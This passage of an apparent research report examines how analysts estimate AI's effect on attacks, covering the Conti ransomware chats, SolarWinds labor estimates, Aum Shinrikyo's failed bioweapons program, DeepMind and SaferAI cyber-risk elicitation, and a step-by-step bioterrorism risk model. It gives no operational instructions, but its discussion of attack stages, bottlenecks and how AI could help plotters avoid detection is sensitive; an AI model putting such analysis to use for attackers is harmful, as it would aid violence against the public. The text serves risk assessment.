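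Even with complete chats, message counts are a questionable measure of a member's importance. Gray and colleagues conclude that the managers who oversaw the work and approved payments were the most important members, partly because they were the best connected. But managers also sent bulk messages to the whole staff, which would make them look well connected regardless of what else they did. A programmer who worked alone for a month might have sent hardly any messages. The Deakin researchers could identify the functions of only 104 of the roughly 450 accounts.

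In the chats, Krebs on Security found that each employee had a set five-day week, and a manager told one tester to work eight hours a day. If all 81 people on the payroll kept that schedule, they worked 3,240 hours a week. The real figure could be higher, since employees complained of working for days without a break.

Those hours supported many attacks at once. Dividing them by the number of attacks would give an average, but would not show how much labor one more attack required. Similarly, a catering firm can divide its office staff's wages by the number of weddings it caters without learning how much office work the next wedding will need.

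Conti was constantly hiring, but that doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of skilled people limited its attacks. Staff turnover was high, so many openings probably just replaced people who had left. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites the openings as a sign that more staff would probably have meant more attacks, which would make AI that replaces skilled labor especially dangerous. That may be right, since in May 2021 Conti's leader wanted to hire 100 more people to work on its software.

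Krebs on Security reports that Conti repeatedly lost control of computers it had broken into because of simple oversights, including at least one unpaid bill. A task list that covered only the hacking would omit bookkeeping, even though Conti lost potential income by neglecting it.

### Nobody outside knows how many people worked on SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Hackers, whom Microsoft linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, tampered with that software and used it to spy on some of its users. More than 17,000 organizations installed the altered version, but the hackers went further into the networks of only about 100 of them.

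At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the best-known estimate of the labor involved in the attack. He said that Microsoft had analyzed all the engineering steps it had seen and estimated that "at least 1,000" engineers had worked on them. The testimony doesn't include the calculation. Smith acknowledged that only the attackers knew everything they had done, while Microsoft, the other companies and the government each had "slices" of that information.

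Microsoft had an interest in how the public saw the attack. ProPublica reports that an employee had warned the company about a flaw that the hackers later used, and left in frustration when it didn't act. A breach seems harder to prevent if 1,000 skilled engineers worked on it than if a small team did. Microsoft's interest is a good reason to want to see how it reached its estimate, though the estimate may still be right.

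Errata Security (2021), a security blog, argues that the real number of people was probably below 100. It claims that reproducing a piece of software takes about ten times as much effort as creating it, because the original programmers can build whatever suits them while an imitator has to match every detail. If Microsoft's engineers had estimated what they would need to repeat the attack, their figure would therefore be about ten times too high. It is plausible that copying takes more effort, but the factor of ten is based on analogies with painting and corporate takeovers. Smith's testimony also describes an estimate of how many people had done the work, not how many Microsoft would need to repeat it.

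The forum essay on SolarWinds mentioned earlier assumes a number in between, 200 hackers, because its author suspects that the executives exaggerated. The operation lasted about 14 months, from a test in October 2019 to its discovery in December 2020, but the essay assumes that each person worked on it for the equivalent of eight 40-hour weeks. That gives 200 × 40 × 8 = 64,000 hours. With the same hours per person, Microsoft's figure of 1,000 engineers would give 320,000 hours.

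Neither headcount rests on any document from the attackers. The eight weeks are also a guess, and they affect the result just as much. The table shows the total hours if each person worked 40 hours a week for either eight weeks or the whole 14 months, which is about 60 weeks:

| People | Eight weeks each | Sixty weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32,000 | 240,000 |
| 200 | 64,000 | 480,000 |
| 1,000 | 320,000 | 2,400,000 |

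The largest figure is 75 times the smallest. More general statements are too vague to help anyone choose between such estimates. For instance, *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, says that sophisticated cyberattacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, which is consistent with most estimates anyone might make for SolarWinds.

It is also unclear which hours of work count as part of the operation. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company FireEye, told the Senate that the same group had been running its campaign for decades. The hackers presumably brought skills and tools from earlier work, and an analyst could reasonably count all, some or none of the time spent developing them.

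An exposure score that averages tasks, weighted by hours, depends only on each task's share of the work, so it would be the same for 64,000 hours as for 320,000 if the shares were the same. An analyst would need the total to estimate how much money or time AI would save. None of the three headcounts is broken down by task, so the SolarWinds record can't supply the shares either.

### Aum Shinrikyo filled the roles and still failed

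Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. In 1995 its members released a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway. They had also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but that program appears to have harmed nobody.

According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan by 1995, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the cult's crimes, while ordinary members staffed the production facilities, probably often without knowing what they were making.

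On paper, then, the program had a leader, scientific expertise, production staff, buildings and money, so an analyst checking off roles would have found most of them filled. But the head of the program wasn't a microbiologist and lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing the work. "Scientist" was too broad a role because it didn't distinguish someone with a relevant degree from someone who had done this kind of work before.

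Aum also shows that a failed attack mainly reveals where the attackers first got stuck. Bleek thinks that the program probably failed at an early stage, but that it would also have failed at several later ones. The second judgment seems sensible, but the cult never gave the later stages a fair test.

How much we can infer about other groups from Aum's failure depends on its cause. If the work was simply too hard, other groups with similar staff would probably fail too, but if Aum was unusually careless, a better-run group might succeed with the same roles. Bleek thinks Aum's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the work. There are too few cases to settle this by comparison, since Bleek knows of only one other non-state group or person that made a similar attempt.

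Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from interviews that a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, held with key members years after their arrest, when some were on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, writes that apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about the biological program before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons that had killed people. Prisoners may misremember events from years earlier or describe them in ways that make themselves look better. The interviews help establish who held which role, but they are a poor source for how many hours anyone worked.

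### Bomb plots show that asking for help is risky

The cases so far concern how attackers did the work, but plotters also have to avoid getting caught, which a list of tasks can easily leave out. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the British research organization GovAI, considers two ways future AI could increase the risk from terrorist bombings. AI could give plotters better technical help than they would otherwise get. It could also make them harder to detect, either by advising them on how to avoid detection or by removing their need to contact other people for support.

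GovAI's preliminary review of past cases found that some plotters got help over the internet from more experienced terrorists, who acted as mentors. The report compares this mentoring to what AI systems are starting to offer. It also found that law enforcement foiled a large fraction of bomb plots. If police stop many plots before the plotters' technical skills are tested, a small change in how often plotters get caught could matter as much as a large improvement in their skills.

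Surprise parties work in a similar way. Suppose 100 people each plan one and ask friends for advice. In 50 cases, a friend lets something slip and the guest of honor finds out. Of the other 50 parties, 40 go well. Now suppose the hosts ask an AI instead, and only 25 guests of honor find out. If 80% of the remaining 75 parties go well, as before, there are 60 successful parties instead of 40. The AI has increased successes by half without improving the food or decorations, so an experiment that measured only their quality would show no uplift.

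Ordinary exposure scoring would miss this effect too. A rater would list the mentor's advice as a task and ask how much faster AI could provide it. But the time saved may matter much less than the plotter no longer having to contact another person, who might be an informant or already under surveillance.

AI probably helps plotters differently depending on whether they already have a capable mentor. Those who do gain little technical skill from AI but may be able to stop contacting the mentor, while those who don't could gain more skill. An analyst therefore needs to decide whether the baseline includes a human mentor before estimating either the gain in skill or the reduction in contact.

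The effect on detection may not be large in practice. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) agrees that contact with human mentors risks detection, but points out that plotters who use AI still have to obtain materials and carry out the attack without anyone noticing. It also cites a survey of incidents in 2025 that documented several plots and attacks involving AI but found only limited evidence that AI had improved the outcome. Using a chatbot also risks detection, since AI companies look for misuse and can report it to the police.

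GovAI's public summary doesn't give the fraction of plots that police foiled, but recent European figures give a rough idea of how often attacks don't succeed. Fortune (2026) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, and that police foiled or the attackers failed to complete about half of them. Those figures cover every kind of terrorist attack and don't separate foiled attacks from failed ones, so they can't be used as a detection rate for bomb plots.

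### The best-known cases are unusual

In an essay for the University of Oslo, the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser recalls writing a master's thesis on terrorism in Europe that discussed no completed attacks. The month Nesser submitted it, bombers killed commuters on trains in Madrid. Nesser later kept a chronology of attacks and foiled plots, and became interested in how the relationship between them affects estimates of a threat.

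Studying only successful attacks makes it very hard to find the bottleneck, the stage that usually stops people, because every necessary stage worked in those attacks. Suppose 100 people try to open a restaurant and 90 of them give up because they can't get a lease. A study of the ten who opened would find that all of them had a chef, a menu and a lease, but it wouldn't show that the lease was what stopped the others. To learn that, the researcher would need to talk to the 90 who gave up.

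Some failed attacks are also harder to find out about than others. A plot that police stop will probably leave court papers, but one that its organizers abandon after a month may leave nothing, even though their reason for giving up could be the best evidence of what was hard. Aum's largest failure, its biological program, might have stayed unknown if the cult hadn't succeeded with another weapon. The authorities didn't recognize the biological attacks at the time, and police who took samples after neighbors complained of a smell didn't have them tested until after the subway attack.

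The record of past bombings overrepresents successes, because a successful bombing is almost impossible to miss, while the record of spying overrepresents operations in which something went wrong, because a perfectly successful one never comes to light. FireEye discovered the SolarWinds hack only because it investigated a breach of its own network, and the committee's chairman wondered aloud whether anyone would otherwise have known. Analysts who combine the two kinds of case can't correct for both biases with a single adjustment.

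Conti is also unusual in its size. Gray and colleagues estimate that about 80 ransomware groups had set up websites for publishing victims' data since 2019, and Conti was among the largest. A group of five may not need the recruiters and payroll clerks that a group with dozens of employees does, so it would be a mistake to assume that every ransomware attack involves Conti's division of labor.

The sources also have different weaknesses. *Toward an Increasingly Heterogeneous Threat* (Nesser, 2014), a chronology of jihadist terrorism in Europe, is based on news reports, court papers, and interviews with academics and security officials. Nesser considers court papers generally good sources in democracies, but warns that every source has some error and potential bias. Prosecutors, for instance, need to prove what the defendants did, but not how long it took or who did routine work such as cleaning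 the building. Leaked chats are less likely to contain stories prepared for outsiders, but they cover only what people chose to type on that system. Victims can describe the damage in detail, but they usually see only the part of the operation that reached their own computers.

Support work and working hours are the least documented parts of all of these cases. People don't need to message each other about work that is always done on time, and Conti's bills appear in the chats mostly because people forgot to pay them. Researchers often know when an operation started and ended, but not how many people worked on it in between. They can fill that gap by asking experts to rate how many resources each stage took, but these ratings are judgments rather than records.

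### What a careful reconstruction can establish

A reconstruction is most reliable when used only to show that certain work took place. The Conti chats leave little doubt that a large ransomware group employed recruiters, testers, administrators and negotiators as well as hackers. We can conclude from this, without estimating hours, that an analysis covering only the hacking would be incomplete.

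Good records can also support minimum figures. For example, the SolarWinds operation lasted at least from October 2019 to December 2020, however many people worked on it. Aum's failure shows that money, a scientist in charge and plenty of staff don't guarantee success, although one case can't show how often such a group would fail.

Relative amounts of labor are sometimes more reliable than totals. In the payroll message, each team's share of the people is within four percentage points of its share of the pay. An analyst could therefore weight the five teams by either headcount or pay and get similar results, without guessing anyone's hours. The weights would apply only to the part of Conti under that manager at the time of the message.

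The "main team" is a bigger problem. Suppose an analyst scores every team from 0 to 100 and weights the scores by headcount. The main team makes up 64% of the people, so if the analyst knows nothing about what it does, the overall score could vary by 64 points even if the scores for the other four teams were perfect. Henseke and colleagues had the same problem with the working hours that their British survey didn't cover, but the analyst here can narrow the range by looking for more evidence. Krebs on Security describes most of Conti's employees in July 2021 as low-level programmers and testers, which rules out some possibilities.

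The analyst should therefore mark each figure as recorded, inferred or guessed, and repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values for the guesses. Readers could then see whether a conclusion depends on Conti's payroll or on an assumption that 200 hackers worked for eight weeks.

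## How have cyberattack stages been turned into estimates of AI's effect?

Few attacks leave a record like Conti's payroll, so researchers usually have to ask specialists for estimates. When this is done in a structured way, it is called expert elicitation. Google DeepMind asked security specialists what it would cost to repeat each stage of some famous attacks. The research group SaferAI asked how likely attackers are to get through each stage, and how much those chances would improve with more capable AI.

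### Thirteen past attacks, priced by stage

Rodriguez and colleagues based DeepMind's framework on how statisticians measure inflation. Just as statisticians track the price of a basket of ordinary goods, DeepMind proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks as AI improves. The framework has four steps: choose the attacks, find their most expensive stages, test AI on the skills those stages need, and combine the results into a score for how much the AI lowers costs.

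To choose which types of attack to include, the researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other intrusions. They picked seven types: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two ways of abusing badly written websites, and using a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about. They favored types that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. Favoring attacks likely to benefit from AI makes sense for a company looking for danger, but it means an average across the seven types would probably overstate AI's effect on cyberattacks in general. The records of attempted AI use also show only what people wanted from AI, not whether it helped them.

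To estimate the costs, the researchers surveyed ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including SolarWinds and the ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. The experts imagined a Google security specialist of median skill repeating each attack without AI, and estimated the days of work and direct expenses for every stage. Each expert took two attacks, so seven attacks got two estimates and the other six got one, which a second expert reviewed.

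Rodriguez and colleagues priced the labor at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total cost:

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Carrying out the final goal | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the tools | 4 | 8.3% |
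| Controlling them remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing them | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all thirteen attacks. The 10% threshold is low, since seven stages with equal shares would have about 14% each and would all count as bottlenecks.

Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of carrying out the final goal from $16,500 to $525,000. If both averages otherwise include every attack, the experts must have put that stage of SolarWinds at about $6.6 million, enough to pay one specialist for 13 years. The forum essay's guess of 200 hackers for eight weeks comes to about 32 years of work, and Microsoft's figure of 1,000 engineers would come to 160 on the same schedule. The $6.6 million covers only one stage, but the same arithmetic implies that this stage accounted for nearly all of the operation's cost. The experts may have guessed low because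 they already knew how the attack had worked.

A costly stage of an attack isn't necessarily the one that stops attackers, and an inexpensive stage might be. The thirteen attacks were also chosen for their impact, so they provide little evidence of where less successful attackers give up.

### Solve rates, but no savings

DeepMind then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the skills that the expensive stages need. It used 50 unpublished "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find text hidden in a practice computer system. The model could take up to 30 steps on each challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That result is now out of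 date because models have become far more capable since.

The model solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection, 30% of those on writing malware, 11% of those on gathering information and 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues say that avoiding detection matters mainly in later stages, such as installing the attacker's tools and controlling them remotely. Those two stages together made up less than 10% of the cost of past attacks, so the model did best where attackers had the least to save. These stages may still matter a great deal, though, because an attack can fail if somebody notices it.

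The framework's last step was supposed to produce a "cost differential score". Rodriguez and colleagues say it could include how long a task takes with AI compared with a baseline, how reliably the AI succeeds and how much expertise its user still needs. They published only the solve rates and a heat map of potential cost reductions by stage and type of attack. They gave no numerical saving for any stage and no overall score.

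The missing calculation would be simple:

total saving = sum over all stages of (share of cost × reduction in that stage's cost)

Suppose cooking is 50% of the cost of a wedding, serving is 30% and planning is 20%. If AI cuts the cost of planning by half and of serving by a tenth, the total cost falls by 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 13%. DeepMind's survey supplies the equivalent shares for a cyberattack, which an analyst lacks when the attack leaves no record of hours. It doesn't supply how much AI reduces the cost of each stage, and solve rates can't replace those figures. An AI that solves 40% of a certain kind of problem might save almost all of the labor if its attempts cost little and failures are obvious, or none if a specialist has to check every answer.

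### A pilot that turned puzzles into probabilities

SaferAI tried to link AI test results to real attacks by asking experts to judge the connection. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), looked at one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group tries to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

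The experts saw five puzzles from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. The easiest had taken the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest had taken five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the chance that the criminals would succeed if their AI could solve that puzzle but none harder. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to make an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it.

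The pilot found that AI models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The experts were sharply divided on the second estimate. Seven stayed for the whole workshop, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The other five gave final estimates of 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75% for the hardest puzzle. The average is 58%, 12 points from the nearest estimate.

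The two lowest estimates came from one discussion group and the three highest from the other. The more worried group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. The other group said that puzzles are neat and isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems. They added that few people know how to use AI well for that work. One member of this group wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

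The question fixed what the AI could do, so the experts' disagreement was about whether solving puzzles is a good guide to real operations. Murray and colleagues say that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift trials. With so few people, it is hard to know how much of the split came from the discussions and how much from who happened to be in each group. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that showing the puzzles in order of difficulty may have encouraged people to raise their estimate each time.

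### Building a baseline for nine scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the approach from one step to nine complete scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). Each scenario combines a kind of attacker, target and attack. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to the most capable governments, and the attacks include invoice fraud, ransomware, sabotage of electricity networks and espionage. The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so their results can't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

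Every scenario multiplies SaferAI's four factors. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the simplest version of the baseline, without significant help from AI, is:

10 groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The researchers checked whether these numbers were plausible together. If the numbers are right, each group of ten people collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which seemed reasonable to the researchers. But the underlying data are poor. For example, one security company's figure for the average ransom was about four times another's.

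A specialist reviewed each baseline. SaferAI's methodology paper describes a test of how carefully one reviewer did this. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but it doesn't show that the original numbers were right. People who start from someone else's estimate may stay too close to it.

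The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step. Because one step can affect the next, SaferAI asks for each step's chance of success assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. This accounts for much of the dependence between steps, but the models still treat every step as either a complete success or a complete failure.

### From benchmark scores to expected harm

The researchers then used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, to estimate how AI would change each factor. BountyBench tests AI on 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. For each factor, the experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the factor's value if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones. They also gave the lowest and highest plausible values and said how confident they were that the true value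 lay between them.

Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, so each expert had to provide 50 estimates with reasons, then do a second round after a discussion. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask about any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success, because raising it to 100% would multiply the overall chance of success by less than 1.18.

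The nine people worked only on the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. SaferAI also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the people.

A simulation then combined the estimates. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplied the values to get a total for the year. Repeating this many times (100,000 in the published ransomware results) produced a spread of possible totals. Each run used one expert for all the factors, so that one expert's high estimate for one factor wasn't combined with another expert's low estimate for a different factor.

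Murray and colleagues report several kinds of uplift from the models. Volume uplift is the number of attempts per attacker times the number of attackers with AI, divided by the same product without AI:

volume uplift = (N_attempts(AI) × N_actors(AI)) ÷ (N_attempts(baseline) × N_actors(baseline))

For example, suppose 20 caterers each take on 30 weddings a year. With AI, there are 25 caterers and each takes on 48. The volume uplift is (48 × 25) ÷ (30 × 20) = 2, so there are twice as many weddings. This formula doesn't measure whether the weddings go well. "Efficacy uplift" does, by dividing the chance of success with AI by the chance without it. The researchers also examined whether AI lets attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims, but they found no simple formula for this, and the results were mixed.

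### Uplift in seven scenarios and a puzzling fall in two

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than in the baseline. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario, and AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. Estimated harm was even higher for a future AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks.

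In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes mislead or hinder attackers. That could happen, but a skilled attacker would presumably stop using a tool that made things worse.

The other part comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of a very high value, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more even ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If those values are 1, 2 and 15, the average is 4. If an estimator narrows the range to 1, 2 and 3, the average falls to 2, even though the most likely value hasn't changed. Some of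 the apparent reduction in harm may therefore have nothing to do with AI. The same narrowing could also have hidden some uplift in the other scenarios that relied on simulated experts.

People and simulated experts gave fairly similar probabilities in the one scenario that both estimated. The simulated experts' figures were within 6% of the people's on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the people's, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so the people's estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the same pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, the results there are too low, unless the simulated experts' lower estimates are the more accurate ones, which nobody knows.

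The nine people also disagreed widely. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The spread in quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

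The experts weren't consistently good at judging their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to be less sure of it and should usually give a wider range. But the correlation between the width of an expert's range and the estimate's distance from the group average had a mean of only 0.38, and varied between experts from 0.08 to 0.8.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the models are more useful for relative judgments, such as which risks to deal with first. That is sensible in general, but the ranking of scenarios is also uncertain here, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, whose narrow ranges affected some scenarios more than others.

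Another weakness is the uncertain link between the benchmarks and the factors they are used to estimate. An AI's score on real vulnerabilities is plausibly related to its ability to break into a network, but it is much less clear why solving puzzles should predict how large a ransom victims pay. SaferAI used Cybench for that factor because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but acknowledged that neither benchmark probably has much to do with ransom size. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although the scenario with the largest uplift was phishing.

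The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, so the real uplift would be smaller if, for example, safeguards stopped half of attackers from getting useful help.

### How this differs from scoring exposure

Exposure scores rate the time AI saves on each task. DeepMind and SaferAI instead look at costs or probabilities for whole stages, which are broader than tasks and may combine the work of several roles. Their models could be used to estimate whether AI makes a stage cheaper or more likely to succeed, but not whether the attackers would need fewer programmers, testers or managers.

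For unskilled attackers, the probability of success is a better measure of AI's effect than time saved, because AI can raise a beginner's chances from almost nothing to something substantial. SaferAI's models also include the number of attackers and the damage they do, which are not part of exposure scores.

Costs are closer than probabilities to what economists measure, because much of the cost of an attack is labor. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they preferred probabilities because costs mix time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one another. DeepMind converts time into money using a $500,000 salary, which values a day of rare expertise the same as a day of routine work. The two measures can also give different bottlenecks, because a stage may be expensive but almost certain to succeed, or cheap but likely to fail. Murray and colleagues regard the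 approaches as complementary, and having both for the same attacks would be useful.

The biggest difference is that neither DeepMind nor SaferAI has anything like the worker surveys economists use to check exposure scores. When raters disagree about an office job, a researcher could watch people do it with and without AI, but nobody can do that with a government's spies.

SaferAI's method avoids having to rate every task again for each new model. Once experts have connected benchmark scores to the four factors, an analyst only has to look up the new model's score. This works until models can solve the whole benchmark, because the mapping ends at the hardest puzzle and can't distinguish between two models that both solve it. Models may reach that point soon. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025.

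### Why publish numbers that nobody should rely on?

SaferAI's main defense of explicit numbers is that they show exactly where experts disagree. In the pilot, one group's estimate was 38% and the other's was 70% or more, and the discussion revealed why they differed. If everyone had written that AI would "significantly" help attackers, the two groups might have seemed to agree. The researchers also point out that industries such as nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods for estimating risk, and had to start with imperfect ones.

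This is a good reason to ask experts for numbers and publish the whole range, but a weaker reason to publish a single total, which people may repeat without the warnings, as they have with exposure scores. One of SaferAI's tables gives the most likely annual harm from ransomware attacks on smaller companies to the nearest hundredth of a cent, even though the 5th percentile is $8.8 million and the 95th is $1.75 billion.

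A second defense of numerical estimates is that they can be proved wrong. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't rise at all, the researchers know they have to revise the model. Outsiders might be able to check at least one of SaferAI's predictions. One of its ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. Even then, it would be hard to know how much of the increase came from AI, because AI models, attackers and defenses would all have changed. SaferAI also wants to predict the results of uplift trials in advance, which would be a cleaner test, although a trial can check only some of a model's factors.

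## How has the risk of bioterrorism been estimated step by step?

Researchers who estimate the damage from cyberattacks can look up thousands of real ones, but biological attacks are far rarer. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, counts fewer than a couple of dozen in history and says this makes it hard to know whether a lack of knowledge or something else holds people back. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts therefore have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

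The most detailed public attempt is probably the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In it, Righetti (2025) tried to work out what the results of AI tests imply about the risk of an attack. For example, if a study found that AI enabled 10% more science graduates to make a virus, how much more likely would an epidemic become?

Righetti considers only one scenario, in which a lone attacker starts an epidemic. "Lone" means one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, so Aum Shinrikyo would not count. An epidemic means at least 10,000 deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference.

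### Six factors, from official statistics to guesswork

Like SaferAI's cyber models, Righetti's model multiplies a series of factors. He estimates them for three groups: specialists with a PhD in laboratory biology, graduates with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else with enough money to try. The last column shows what he changes when AI passes two thresholds, described below.

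| Factor | Specialists | Graduates | Others | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the background and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | No change |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 40%, 11%, 1% |
| Share of those who could also manage the rest of the operation | 67% | 26% | 26% | No change |
| People per million who try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.3, 0.06, 0.02 |
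| Chance that an attempt causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | No change |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | No change |

The evidence is best for the first and last factors. American statistics show how many people earn each kind of degree and how much money they have, although Righetti has to extrapolate to the rest of the world. For deaths, he uses records of natural epidemics, some going back to 1600, but the average depends heavily on a few enormous ones. Most of the estimates he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill over 100 million people, the range falls to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

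For two other factors he relies mainly on reference classes, which are groups of roughly similar events with known outcomes. To estimate how many capable people could manage the rest of the operation, he looks at terrorists who tried to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a database of 581 attempts, 45% succeeded, but only 26% of the 82 attempts by individuals did. He also considers heists (18 of 23 succeeded) and plots to assassinate American presidents (two of 32 injured the target). These rates differ widely, so Righetti has to judge which comparison is closest.

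The number of people who would try is even harder to estimate. Righetti read case studies of past plotters and asked whether each might have chosen an epidemic if it had been possible. He counted about two such cases in 30 years, or roughly 0.01 per million graduates a year. An estimate based on assassination attempts is about 0.1 per million. His figure of 0.03 is between the two. Some forecasters gave answers as high as 100 per million, which he found so unreasonable that he thought they might have misunderstood the question.

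The remaining two factors are mostly judgment. Experts disagreed strongly about laboratory work: some thought that even a specialist would struggle outside their own field, while others thought most beginners could succeed. Righetti estimates the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic by multiplying three rough probabilities (40%, 50% and 80%) and rounding the result up from 16% to 20%. This estimate is based largely on private conversations, and Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive. That seems justified, but it means outsiders can't check the figure.

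Righetti also uses terrorist case studies and a survey to estimate how long people would keep trying. He uses diets and gym memberships as a sanity check. Of every 100 people willing to spend a month on an attack, he thinks about 32 would spend three months, 16 would spend six and eight would spend a year. Without advanced AI, a graduate who succeeds would probably need many months. To make a large difference, AI would therefore have to help people before they gave up.

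### Why the table doesn't multiply out

Righetti's summary tables mislabel the third factor. They describe it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the main text defines it as the share who succeed. The text must be right, because it says that specialists are better at overcoming these obstacles, while the label would mean that the authorities stop specialists twice as often as beginners. The value for graduates also differs between the tables (26% or 33%) and one paragraph of the text (50%).

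Even with the label corrected, the numbers don't produce the published totals. Multiplying the first three rows gives about 20,000 specialists, 52,000 graduates and 52,000 others, a total of 124,000 people who could carry out the work, but Righetti reports 89,000. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people implies 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports about 2,000.

He calculates the totals by simulation, as SaferAI does, and his headline figures are the medians, or middle results. They don't match the table mainly because some of its central values, including the 2.5 million deaths, appear to be averages, which can be far from the medians when the ranges are this lopsided. If nine weddings each lose a caterer $1,000 and a tenth loses $100,000, the median loss is $1,000 and the average is $10,900.

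The average is a better single estimate of the chance of an attack than the median, because it takes into account small chances that the risk is high. For example, a one-in-ten possibility that the true risk is 10% adds a full percentage point to the average. Judging by Righetti's ranges, the averages are probably more than twice the medians he reports.

### The risk rises about sevenfold

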